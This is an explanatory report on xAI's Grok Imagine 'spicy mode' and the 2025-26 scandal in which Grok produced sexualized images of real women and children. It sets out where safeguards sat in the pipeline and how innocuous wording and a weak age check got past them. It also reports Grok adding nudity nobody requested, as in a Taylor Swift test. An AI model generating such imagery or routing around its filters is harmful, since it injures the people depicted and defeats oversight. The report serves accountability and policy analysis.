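# Grok Imagine's "spicy mode" and xAI's marketing of Grok as the less restricted chatbot

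## Grok, Grok Imagine and the three ways to make an image with them

xAI, an American company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023, makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and code, and produces images and video. Musk had bought the social network Twitter in late 2022 and renamed it X the following July, and Grok has been part of X since its release in November 2023. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, a tool for generating, editing and animating images. It offered four presets for turning a still image into a video (Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy), and the Spicy preset produced sexualized content and nudity.

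In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized pictures. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts on X over a few days contained sexualized images of women. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations.

On 28 March 2025 xAI and X Corp., which runs X, became sister companies under one holding company, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the whole group, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk announced the latest name in October after President Trump pressed for "super intelligence" as the term for AI, as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company was called xAI during nearly all the events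 in this report.

In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection suit over Grok's images, the City of Baltimore identifies Musk as chief executive of both xAI and SpaceX and as the holder of a controlling interest in X Corp. Musk therefore controlled both the company that built the image generator and the network where its images appeared.

### The three routes

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the product fitted together. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok first produced images in August 2024 using another company's model, which xAI replaced with its own, Aurora, that December. In March 2025 the @Grok account, which replies in public when X users tag it, began making pictures from text. About a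 month later it began editing existing ones. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognizable after an edit.

"Grok Imagine" is the name of both a model and the tool with the four presets, which launched on 4 August, according to Baltimore's complaint. The distinction matters for blame. A picture that @Grok posted in January 2026 came from the same model as a spicy-mode video, but the person who asked for it had typed a request under a post and had not chosen a preset.

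The Edit image button arrived on 23 and 24 December 2025. It appeared on pictures posted to X, including other people's, and clicking it took the user to the Grok website to make the change. X's phone app had offered image editing since at least April, in a menu that opened when the user pressed and held an image, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). On the web, the new button came up as soon as the mouse passed over a picture. People who posted photographs had no setting to opt out. Some users suggested uploading pictures as GIFs, on which the button did not appear, but PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) notes that this lowered the quality.

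Standalone Grok, the app and website outside X, had the widest range of functions. Baltimore alleges that it could also generate more explicit material than @Grok. (X has a private Grok chat tab as well, which the Commissioner treats as a separate product. Its results, like those of standalone Grok, stay hidden from others unless the user shares a link.)

| Route | Who could use it | Public by default? | Spicy preset? |
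|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Any X user; from 8 January 2026, only paying subscribers | Yes, in a public thread | No; the user typed a request in a post |
| Edit image button | Any X user, on pictures anyone had posted | No; the user downloaded the result or chose to post it | Not on the button itself, which led to the Grok website |
| Standalone Grok | Anyone with an xAI account, which could be linked to an X account | No; others needed a link | Yes, in Grok Imagine |

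Two entries for the button are less certain than the rest. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on Christmas Day that edits were posted as replies to the original post. The Commissioner found that users first received the result on the Grok website and then decided what to do with it. The Commissioner's account deserves more weight because the Commissioner had written submissions from both companies. It is also unclear whether people who used the button then saw the Spicy preset. The Commissioner never mentions the preset, but PiunikaWeb noted a second button beside the first for making a video from any photo, so the preset may have been only a click or two away.

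Baltimore and the Commissioner also differ somewhat on which route did the damage. Baltimore calls the Edit image button a key driver of the abuse, and the timing fits: Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that complaints poured in after its release. The Commissioner mainly blames @Grok, but also links the heightened harm to the button's arrival. They could both be right, if the button drew attention to editing and people then found it quicker to tag the account. The public estimates, though, measure only what appeared on X. When the Commissioner asked how many harmful images standalone Grok had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

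### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a stranger wants a sexualized version of a holiday photograph that a woman posted on X. A company can place safeguards, or measures to stop forbidden images, at several points between the photograph and the finished picture. xAI told the Commissioner that it had several in place before the scandal: filters on requests and outputs, lists of known abuse images, and content moderation.

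Editing a photograph starts with uploading it. On X, the woman in the picture has already done this herself, so a stranger only has to point Grok at it. At this stage, a company could ask whether the person in the photograph has agreed to the edit, or let her switch editing off. Neither xAI nor X Corp. had any process for obtaining consent, and both argued that responsibility lay with the user. xAI did compare images with lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of abuse images already known to the authorities. This check misses new holiday photographs and pictures Grok has just made, because they aren't on the lists.

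The next safeguards apply to the person making the request: terms of use, a login requirement and limits on how much one user can ask for. xAI's terms barred pornographic depictions of real people. In its privacy assessment of Grok, the company also relied on a cap on queries from people who had not logged in, reasoning that this would push bad actors into using accounts it could ban. The cap could do little about misuse of @Grok, since everyone who tags that account is already logged in to X. The Commissioner's broader criticism was that xAI had planned for a few malicious people and had not considered that a large number of users might misuse Grok at once.

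Software can then check the wording of the request before an image is generated. xAI used classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories, and some of these looked for particular keywords, such as "child". The company can also tell the model what to refuse in a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before every user's request. A keyword check can miss a harmful request phrased in harmless words. The companies told the Commissioner that this happened in December, when users got sexualized images out of @Grok with innocuous-sounding terms. xAI later said that it was developing a check that considers the context of a request, which suggests that the earlier checks took little account of context.

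Then the model makes the edit. The safeguard at this step comes from training. For example, the developer can leave sexual images out of the training data so that the model draws nudity badly or not at all. This protection is the hardest to get around by rewording a prompt, but a company that wants to sell a spicy mode has mostly given it up. A model that can draw an invented naked adult can usually put a real person's face on the body, so preventing such images then depends on the checks before and after the edit. The July 2025 upgrade made this more serious because the woman in an altered photograph would still look like herself. A model can also add sexual content the user didn't ask for. Baltimore alleges that Grok produced sexualized images from very limited prompts, a failure that no filter on the wording of prompts would catch.

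A second classifier can check the finished picture for nudity or for signs that the subject is a child. It will detect explicit nudity reasonably well. It will do worse with a woman in a bikini, because the result looks like any other beach photograph. The harm is that she was wearing a coat in the original, which the classifier could detect only by comparing the two pictures. Filtering becomes harder still if a product permits some nudity, because the classifier can no longer reject every naked body. It has to determine whether the picture shows a real person, which the image alone may not reveal. It also has to estimate age, and its estimates are least reliable for teenagers, where accuracy matters most.

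The three routes differ most in the last step, publication. Standalone Grok shows the image only to the user who requested it. @Grok posted it directly in the thread, often beneath the woman's own photograph, and nobody reviewed it first. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of @Grok, arguing that the account was only another way to reach existing services. The Commissioner was right to reject that reasoning, because even if the edit is identical, @Grok shows it to everyone who can see the thread instead of one person.

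After publication a platform can still search for bad posts, take reports, delete pictures and suspend accounts, but these measures come late. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled Grok's images from those weeks, and 29 percent of the sexualized images of children it found were still up on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X removed a post, the image often remained reachable at its own web address. Reporting also depends on somebody seeing the picture. If a stranger alters a woman's photograph in standalone Grok and keeps the result or shares it privately, she cannot report it because she does not know it exists.

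### Undressing, NCII and CSAM

Undressing means using AI to alter a photograph of a real person so that they appear naked or in revealing clothes. Tools that do this are called nudify tools. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), issued when 35 state attorneys general jointly pressed the company, also uses the term, describing users prompting Grok to "undress" women and children.

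NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM is child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material where the law provides for it. The act of undressing someone in an image does not always produce NCII or CSAM as a given law defines them. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that many of the requests to Grok were for bikinis or lingerie. A statute that defines "intimate" as naked may not cover such pictures, however humiliating they are for the person shown. For this reason, Canadian legislators amended a criminal-law bill in April 2026 to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images.

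Coverage of Grok often fails to distinguish three kinds of sexual image that raise different problems. Images of invented adults show nobody who could be wronged by them, many countries allow them, and the arguments about them concern age limits and taste. For sexualized images of real adults, the deciding question is whether the person consented. The Commissioner observed that the companies' terms did not seem to forbid sexualized deepfakes made with the subject's agreement, and conceded that checking for agreement might be impractical on such a service. Consent is irrelevant to sexualized images of children, which are illegal in some countries even when the child does not exist.

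The best-known estimates do not make these distinctions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. According to Particle News's summary, the group cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts and had not determined consent. Its total may therefore include invented adults and people who had asked for pictures of themselves. Many of the images did show real people, including politicians, singers and a child whose selfie somebody had altered. But official documents have presented the estimates as more definite than they were. The Commissioner's report opens with news accounts of millions of "sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals". Baltimore's complaint says The New York Times found 1.8 million images that sexualized real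 women, men and children, but the newspaper had estimated 1.8 million posts that most likely contained sexualized imagery of women.

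## How xAI marketed Grok as refusing less than ChatGPT and Gemini

The word "spicy" entered Grok's marketing 21 months before the video preset. xAI introduced the chatbot on 3 November in *Announcing Grok* (2023), promising that it would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The company also said Grok had "a rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humor not to use it. *Elon Musk Announces Grok* (2023), a news report from that week, pointed out that xAI had not explained what it meant by "spicy".

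The context suggests politics and manners, and nothing in the post points to sex. xAI wrote that it wanted its tools to be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views" and that it would empower users "subject to the law". In April 2023, Musk had told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and had proposed a rival called TruthGPT. PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok* reports that at the launch Musk described Grok as "based", online slang for independent-minded, and fond of sarcasm. Musk also shared a screenshot of Grok answering a question about making cocaine, and said the information was already on the web.

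SlashGear's *Elon Musk's xAI Reveals Grok, An AI Chatbot That Answers 'Spicy Questions'* reported that xAI offered Grok only to selected Americans who paid $16 a month for X Premium+, the network's top subscription. ChatGPT's reply to Fortune (2023) stated that it would not answer questions on political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories or "nonsensical content". A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of how it behaves, but xAI marketed Grok as an alternative to these kinds of refusal.

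xAI used much the same vocabulary for three kinds of "less restricted" chatbot: one that argues contested political positions when a user asks, one that swears and insults people, and one that takes part in erotic role-play or makes nude pictures. A company can allow any of these without the others, and in 2023 xAI was advertising political bluntness and some rudeness.

### "Woke" rivals, fun mode and the first image generator

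The political pitch for Grok was based on Musk's complaint that rivals had made their chatbots "woke". Replying to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Musk wrote that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. He proposed a "maximally truth-seeking" model instead. But after Grok's release to Premium+ subscribers in December 2023, users found that it gave progressive answers to some political questions. The slogan was only about answering questions, not about which side Grok would take.

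Grok had a "fun" mode in which it was rude and made jokes. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, described Grok's style as perpetual satire and said the promise of spicy answers helped it go viral.

In August 2024, xAI released Grok-2 to X's paying subscribers with an image generator built on Flux, a model from the startup Black Forest Labs. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" Fortune (2024) wrote that this claim rested on a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails and that, judging by gleeful posts from Musk's fans, the hands-off approach was central to the product's appeal.

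David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for their early 2026 Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that most companies with image generators then avoided realistic pictures of real people. A rude joke usually affects only the subscriber who asked for it, while a realistic picture of a real person affects someone who never used the product. xAI had extended its permissive approach to such pictures without changing how it marketed Grok.

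On 6 December 2024, xAI opened Grok to people without a subscription, with limits on use. Three days later, it replaced Flux, a supplier's image generator, with its own model, Aurora. After that, xAI could no longer hold a supplier responsible for what its generator had been trained to draw.

### How the pitch became sexual in 2025

As late as January 2025, xAI described its next provocative feature, "Unhinged Mode", as deliberately rude. Musk had teased the mode in April 2024. TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* (2025) reported that xAI had promised responses "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", in the style of an amateur stand-up comic, on an updated FAQ page. TechCrunch could not find the mode in the product.

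Within weeks, xAI released Unhinged as one of several personalities for Grok's new voice feature. When the AI researcher Riley Goodside kept interrupting it in a demonstration, it responded with insults and a 30-second scream, according to The Decoder. The other personalities included a storyteller, a meditation guide, a professor, an unlicensed therapist, a believer in UFOs and Bigfoot, and "Sexy", which xAI marked 18+. Techzine compared "Sexy" to a phone sex line and noted that ChatGPT's voice mode did not allow such conversations.

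With this persona, xAI's marketing shifted from bluntness and rudeness to sex. xAI had promoted earlier features as more honest or funnier than the competition, and users might get sexual material from them by pushing. This persona was explicitly for sexual content, and the menu listed it by name. The Decoder reported that xAI was still presenting itself as the "uncensored" alternative, a word that by then covered conspiracy talk, screaming and simulated phone sex.

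Musk announced the voice feature in February alongside Grok 3, a new model that went first to paying subscribers. Within hours, X raised the price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month. Free users got Grok 3 three days after the announcement.

In July 2025, xAI introduced Ani, an animated "companion" with a voice, drawn in the anime style with a black corset and fishnet tights. Users who kept talking to her unlocked further levels, and at level three she appeared in lingerie, according to the International Business Times, which also said other AI firms had generally avoided adult-oriented bots. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained xAI's instructions for Ani, in which the company told the model to play a jealous, possessive and sexually forward character who expected the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". xAI instructed another companion to create a connection that would leave users "breathless and wanting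 more right now".

The "Sexy" voice had come with an adult label, but xAI put Ani in a general-purpose chatbot app rated 12+ in Apple's store. The Christian Post reported that Grok's own guidelines barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission between 13 and 17. Parents could switch on a "kids mode", but users could still reach Ani with it on, according to a report carried by Inbox.lv.

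In July, after Musk announced that Grok had been "significantly improved", the chatbot posted antisemitic material and praised Hitler, and xAI reversed some of the changes. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) asked whether users had goaded Grok into the posts or its standing instructions were at fault. xAI released Grok Imagine and its Spicy preset a few weeks later.

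By September, Business Insider (2025) was describing Ani, the voice modes and the spicy setting as parts of a single "deliberately provocative" design. In *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, Tangermann wrote more harshly that Musk had promised an "anti-woke" alternative to ChatGPT and had instead built a tool for sexually charged conversation. Tangermann has the order of events right, but "instead" is too strong, because xAI also kept working on the political promise.

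SpaceX's lawyers later blurred the same distinction between frank opinions and sexual content. In the prospectus for its share offering in May 2026, SpaceX named "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes together as features meant to give "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. "Candid" is a fair word for an opinion about a politician but an odd one for a video of a woman undressing. The passage appeared among the company's risks. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reported that SpaceX warned investors these modes could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation.

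### Does Grok refuse less?

xAI's claim that Grok refuses less was mostly true for political speech. The most direct test comes from SpeechMap, a volunteer project run by a developer who goes by xlr8harder. It sends models requests for help with controversial speech, and a second model classifies each reply as complete, evasive or refused. In April 2025, Grok 3 answered 96.2 percent of the prompts, compared with an average of 71.3 percent for all models, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported. The developer said that OpenAI's models had become less willing to answer over time while xAI's were becoming more willing, but conceded that technical errors by model suppliers added noise to the results.

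Later that year SpeechMap began ranking companies, using a six-month moving average that gives the most weight to their newest models. xAI came first of 19, Google seventh, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth. The same update reported that xAI's Grok 4 Fast had initially scored only about 78 percent. After that result came out, someone from xAI wrote to ask for a retest. The company had changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals, and the score rose to 94.1 percent with reasoning switched on (the model works through a problem before replying) and to 97.9 percent without it. So xAI watched its refusal rate closely enough to respond to a volunteer's benchmark, and it could raise the score by 16 to 20 points without retraining the model.

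By 2026, Grok had lost its lead in SpeechMap's ranking to the French company Mistral. SpeechMap reported that Grok 4.20 completed 98.2 percent of requests with reasoning on but 62.6 percent with it off, which is close to the average of 63.6 percent across all 569,000 replies in its collection. Google had meanwhile climbed to third, so Grok's contrast with Gemini was much weaker than its contrast with ChatGPT.

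SpeechMap also replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because this cut the cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. This is awkward because xAI's own models are among those being judged. The change made little difference overall. About 5 percent of verdicts changed, and the total share of complete answers moved by about a tenth of a percentage point, though Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3. The switch can't explain xAI's lead in 2025, because an OpenAI model had judged those results.

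A second comparison produced a similar result for xAI but different results for nearly every other company. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, rated Grok 4 the most open of eight models on contested social and political issues, followed by GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mistral's model came sixth. On SpeechMap, OpenAI and Anthropic were near the bottom and Mistral near the top. Much of the difference is probably because the two projects tested different models with different questions. How far ChatGPT appears to lag behind Grok therefore depends heavily on the test used.

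The newest evidence comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. For *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board asked ten models from six companies, including xAI, for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments. It compared five countries that punish criticism of the authorities with five that do not, and sent every request from an Australian internet address. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the freer countries and 34 percent of those about the repressive ones, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). In its executive summary, the Board names every company except xAI (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) as having models that were significantly less likely to criticize repressive regimes. The omission points in Grok's favor, but it is weaker evidence than a figure for Grok itself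 would be.

All three projects tested political and social speech, and their results support the promise xAI made in 2023. They did not test Ani or nude video. For those, the evidence that xAI was less restrictive is simply that it sold products its larger rivals did not.

### Ratings of xAI's safety work

A company could refuse very little and still manage its worst risks well, and xAI said it would. In the 2023 announcement, it promised to develop "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has in effect checked that promise. TIME reported that SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, put xAI last of six companies, with 0 out of 5. By July 2025, xAI's score was 18 percent, also according to TIME.

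The fullest version is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), which scores twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. The scores are based only on written commitments about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and not on refusals or sexual images.

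xAI scored 16 percent, a little under the median of 18. Its score for identifying risks was 22 percent, level with Google DeepMind and above the median. For treating them, which covers filters, monitoring and security, it got 5 percent, the lowest of the twelve. On paper, then, xAI described dangers about as well as its competitors and committed itself to doing less about them. Even the paper may flatter the company. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document that reports a model's test results) although it had undertaken to share such results, and that it removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its policy.

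The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their policies. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Rating | xAI | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 18% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 16% | 33% | 20% | 34% |
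| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | D | C+ | C | C+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (4.3 is the top score) | 0.65 (F) | 2.28 | 2.01 | 2.66 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine between the two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. In the later edition it received an F for current harms, and reviewers cited the mass production of CSAM and the use of Grok to nudify people, including minors. The scandal cannot fully explain that grade, because xAI already had an F for current harms in the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 8 November, weeks before the Edit image button existed.

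A model that will write a satirical poem about any government can come from a company with comparatively good safeguards. Google ranks third on both SpeechMap, which tests refusals, and the 2026 safety index. Other rankings suggest a trade-off, since Mistral leads SpeechMap but is last in the safety index, while Anthropic is near the bottom of SpeechMap and first for safety. Google's results show that xAI could have offered the political openness it advertised without having weak safeguards in other areas.

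### xAI's reasons

Free expression is xAI's best argument. SpeechMap's developer points out that people increasingly use AI models to write, search and argue. A few companies' refusal rules can therefore narrow what the public finds easy to say. The Oversight Board's result gives this concern some support. A user in Australia who asks for a flyer against a foreign dictatorship is more likely to be refused than one who asks for a flyer against a democracy, and will seldom learn why. xAI did reduce such refusals, which is useful.

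Truth-seeking is a different argument. It gives no reason to build the companion character Ani, and Grok's record supports it less well. A chatbot that answers everything can still answer wrongly or with a slant. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before replying, in one case to a question about the Middle East that had not mentioned him. That November, Grok was ranking Musk as "the world's top human".

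Of the three arguments, only adult choice covers sexual content. Musk gave a version of it in January 2026, when he said that Grok with adult settings on would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States, much as an R-rated film does. Many people would accept that standard, which requires the viewer to be an adult and the person shown to be imaginary. xAI was lax about the viewer's age from the start, as Ani's rating shows. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Grok that January with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It found poor age verification and failing content moderation, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Grok also edited photographs of real people, so the person shown was not always imaginary.

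Musk's other defense was that Grok follows the law of each country or state, which repeats the "subject to the law" condition in the 2023 post. This limit is generous and sensible for political speech in a free country, but it works badly for altered photographs because it permits anything legislators have not yet banned. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that does not draw a hard line at unpleasant material faces a more complex problem with more gray areas.

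### Selling to users a late entrant did not have

xAI began a year after ChatGPT and could not claim to have the best model. By its own figures, Grok-1 scored 73 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. It also trailed GPT-4 on a coding test and on a Hungarian school mathematics exam. A willingness to answer what others refused was cheaper to offer than a lead in ability, and the bigger companies had reputations that made it hard for them to copy.

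Siddiqui and colleagues, who interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, connect the sexual material to a push to get people to use Grok more. After leaving government in May 2025, Musk spent long stretches at xAI's offices and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Instructions telling a companion to be jealous and to revive a flagging conversation suit that metric well. But the adults-only voice had come out months before, so Musk's return can at most have sped up a change that had already begun. The political pitch is older still, since Musk was complaining about politically correct chatbots before xAI had any product to sell, and this makes it hard to dismiss as a mere bid for customers.

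It is unclear whether marketing Grok as less restricted attracted users. Grok had long sat dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. It reached the top ten in January 2026, and its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January, during the undressing scandal, were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. The rise may reflect demand for the images, curiosity about the news, or Musk's constant posts about a new model, and download counts cannot separate these causes.

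According to the investor Tunguz's account of SpaceX's prospectus, 117 million of X's 550 million monthly users used Grok's AI features, and the AI segment had annual revenue of $3.2 billion. That segment includes X, so only part of the revenue came from Grok. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that the segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025. A business losing that much has a strong reason to keep any feature that retains users, whatever its founder believes about free speech.

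It is uncertain how much of Grok's use was sexual. The tech publication The Information reported in 2026 that pornographic images, videos and adult role-play made up more than half of Grok's traffic, according to Herald Business. That figure came from two unnamed former employees, which is thin evidence. It also measures traffic rather than users or revenue, and one person making videos all evening can generate more traffic than many people who each ask a single question. The report also said users were sending requests for pornographic images to Grok's coding model, apparently because it cost less, which is hard to explain by marketing alone.

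## The launch of spicy mode in August 2025

xAI announced Grok Imagine in the last days of July 2025, in a post from Grok's account on X. Mati Roy, an xAI employee, followed with a thread of sample videos, among them a robot and an "alien tribal woman". X labeled the thread as adult content, and Musk shared it. Roy also wrote that the tool's videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity". That post seemed to have gone by 30 July, when Burga (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos*, reported on it for TIME. A second post from Roy, which also disappeared, said the tool would make photorealistic videos of people, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the usual internet label for sexual material.) So before most people could try the tool, an employee had said publicly that it could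 do both nudity and lifelike human beings.

Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that opposes pornography in general, objected at once, telling TIME there was no confirmation that the tool would block pornography resembling a recognizable person. xAI did not immediately respond to TIME's questions.

At that point xAI seemed to be planning a slow release. ProPakistani's *Grok Has a New “Spicy Mode” That Can Generate NSFW Content* (2025) reported that only employees and selected influencers had access, and that Grok's account told everyone else to subscribe to SuperGrok, xAI's paid plan, and join a waitlist for October. A few days later, on Sunday 3 August, Musk posted that subscribers to SuperGrok and to X's Premium+ could use Imagine in Grok's iPhone app, according to MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds*.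 Most reports date the launch to the next day, Monday 4 August, and Musk counted usage from that day.

On 7 August xAI made the tool free for all users, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). This letter to American regulators also gives the most careful description of how the preset worked that month. The paywall had lasted three days and was a modest safeguard, since subscribers have to give payment details and a casual prankster may not bother.

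### Musk's promotion and the usage figures

Musk did much of the advertising himself. He posted a clip of a scantily clad angel made with Imagine and told people to think of the tool as "AI Vine", after Twitter's defunct app for six-second videos. Schwartz reports in *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* that Musk promised a better version of the app every few days, and that xAI also recommended Imagine to businesses making advertisements and teachers animating their lessons. The headlines focused on the spicy setting, although Imagine was a general-purpose tool.

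ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025) quotes Musk's first usage figures of 14 million images on one day and more than 20 million on the next. He then gave a total of over 34 million since Monday, the sum of the two days.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. They count still images, not videos, although *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) put them under a heading about "millions of clips". They also include images that nobody specifically wanted. A reporter found that week that a single request could produce more than 30 images, and at that rate 34 million images would take only a little over a million requests. Musk's figures do not show how many people went on to choose Spicy. They do show that by the second day the tool was producing so many images that a filter that failed on only a small share of them would still fail often.

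### From a sentence to a video

To make a spicy video in the first week, a subscriber opened the Imagine tab in the iPhone app and typed or spoke a description. Grok returned a scrolling feed of still pictures, which could be photorealistic, anime or illustration. The user opened one, tapped "make video" in the corner and picked Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy from a menu. The app then turned the picture into a short looping clip with sound effects and music but no speech. A user could also start from a picture on the phone. There was no way to go straight from words to video, as Google's Veo 3 allowed, according to Tom’s Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. (Users of the Android version were reporting that they could make only stills.)

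This two-stage design affected which safeguards could work. Software could check the wording of the user's request at the first stage, but at the second the user could choose from a menu. If someone asked for an ordinary picture and then tapped Spicy, a filter on the wording of requests would not detect anything sexual, because that instruction came from xAI's preset. The remaining options were to check the still picture before animating it and to check the finished video.

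The clips were almost certainly six seconds long, though press reports disagreed. Tom's Guide and MediaPost gave 15 seconds, while Burga and Schwartz gave about six. Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) and ChannelNews' *Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ Sparks Outrage After Generating Deepfake of Taylor Swift* also gave 15, but both described six-second videos, in Cyber Daily's case Musk's own demonstration. A later version, Grok Imagine 1.0, was still limited to ten seconds, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The 15-second figure may originally have referred to how long the tool took to make a clip, since Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) reported that users could turn images into videos "in 15 seconds".

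SuperGrok cost $30 a month. Schwartz put Premium+ at $35, slightly less than the $40 that X had introduced in February. Tom's Guide listed SuperGrok at $300 a year, which fits a discount for paying annually. It also listed Premium+ at $84 a year, but that would be $7 a month and is probably the price of a cheaper subscription. Making a spicy video therefore cost at least about $30 from 4 August and was free from 7 August.

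### The age check

A reporter in Britain who downloaded the Grok app saw no request for their age until they first chose Spicy. The age prompt required no proof and did not appear again.

The Consumer Federation's letter describes two versions of the age check. On phones, a box headed "Year Born" opened with 2000 already selected, which would make the user 24 or 25. On the web, Grok showed two buttons, with "I am 18 or over" highlighted in white text on black and "I am not over 18" in regular text.

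The phone version started at the year 2000, so a teenager could pass the age check by accepting the year on the screen. Any check that relies on the user's word will let through a teenager who lies, but an empty box would at least have made a 13-year-old choose a false year. There is no obvious reason for starting at 2000 other than speed. The letter called both designs "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that steer people toward the choice a company prefers.

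The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), which signed the letter, wrote on 20 August that Spicy appeared when a user had turned on NSFW mode in Grok's settings. None of the journalists who tested Spicy mentioned this setting. xAI may have added it during the month, or it may have applied to only some versions of the app. Either way, the setting would have made little difference, because a child could turn it on.

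Musk recommended the tool's voice control for children, saying they would love speaking their requests instead of typing them, according to The Verge's launch story, *xAI’s new Grok image and video generator has a ‘spicy’ mode*. The voice control was in the same tab of the app as the spicy preset.

The age check probably fell short of British law, because it relied on a year of birth that nobody verified. Since late July, platforms showing explicit images in Britain had been required to verify age by methods that were "technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair", as BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* explained. Ofcom, the media regulator, confirmed to the BBC that the rules covered AI tools able to generate pornography. It said it was working to make sure platforms had appropriate safeguards, but it did not announce any action against xAI.

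### What the press tests found

Jess Weatherbed ran the best-known and most informative test and described it on 5 August in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). Weatherbed paid for a subscription through a new Apple account and asked for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift enjoying a music festival with male friends. The Verge had picked Swift on purpose. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of her had spread so widely on X that the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. Weatherbed told the BBC the team had assumed that if xAI protected any celebrity, it would protect Swift first.

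Grok produced more than 30 pictures, several already showing Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed opened one of the singer in a skirt and halter top, chose Spicy and confirmed a birth year. The resulting video showed Swift stripping and dancing topless. This was Weatherbed's first attempt, and the request had not mentioned nudity. The likeness was imperfect but recognizable.

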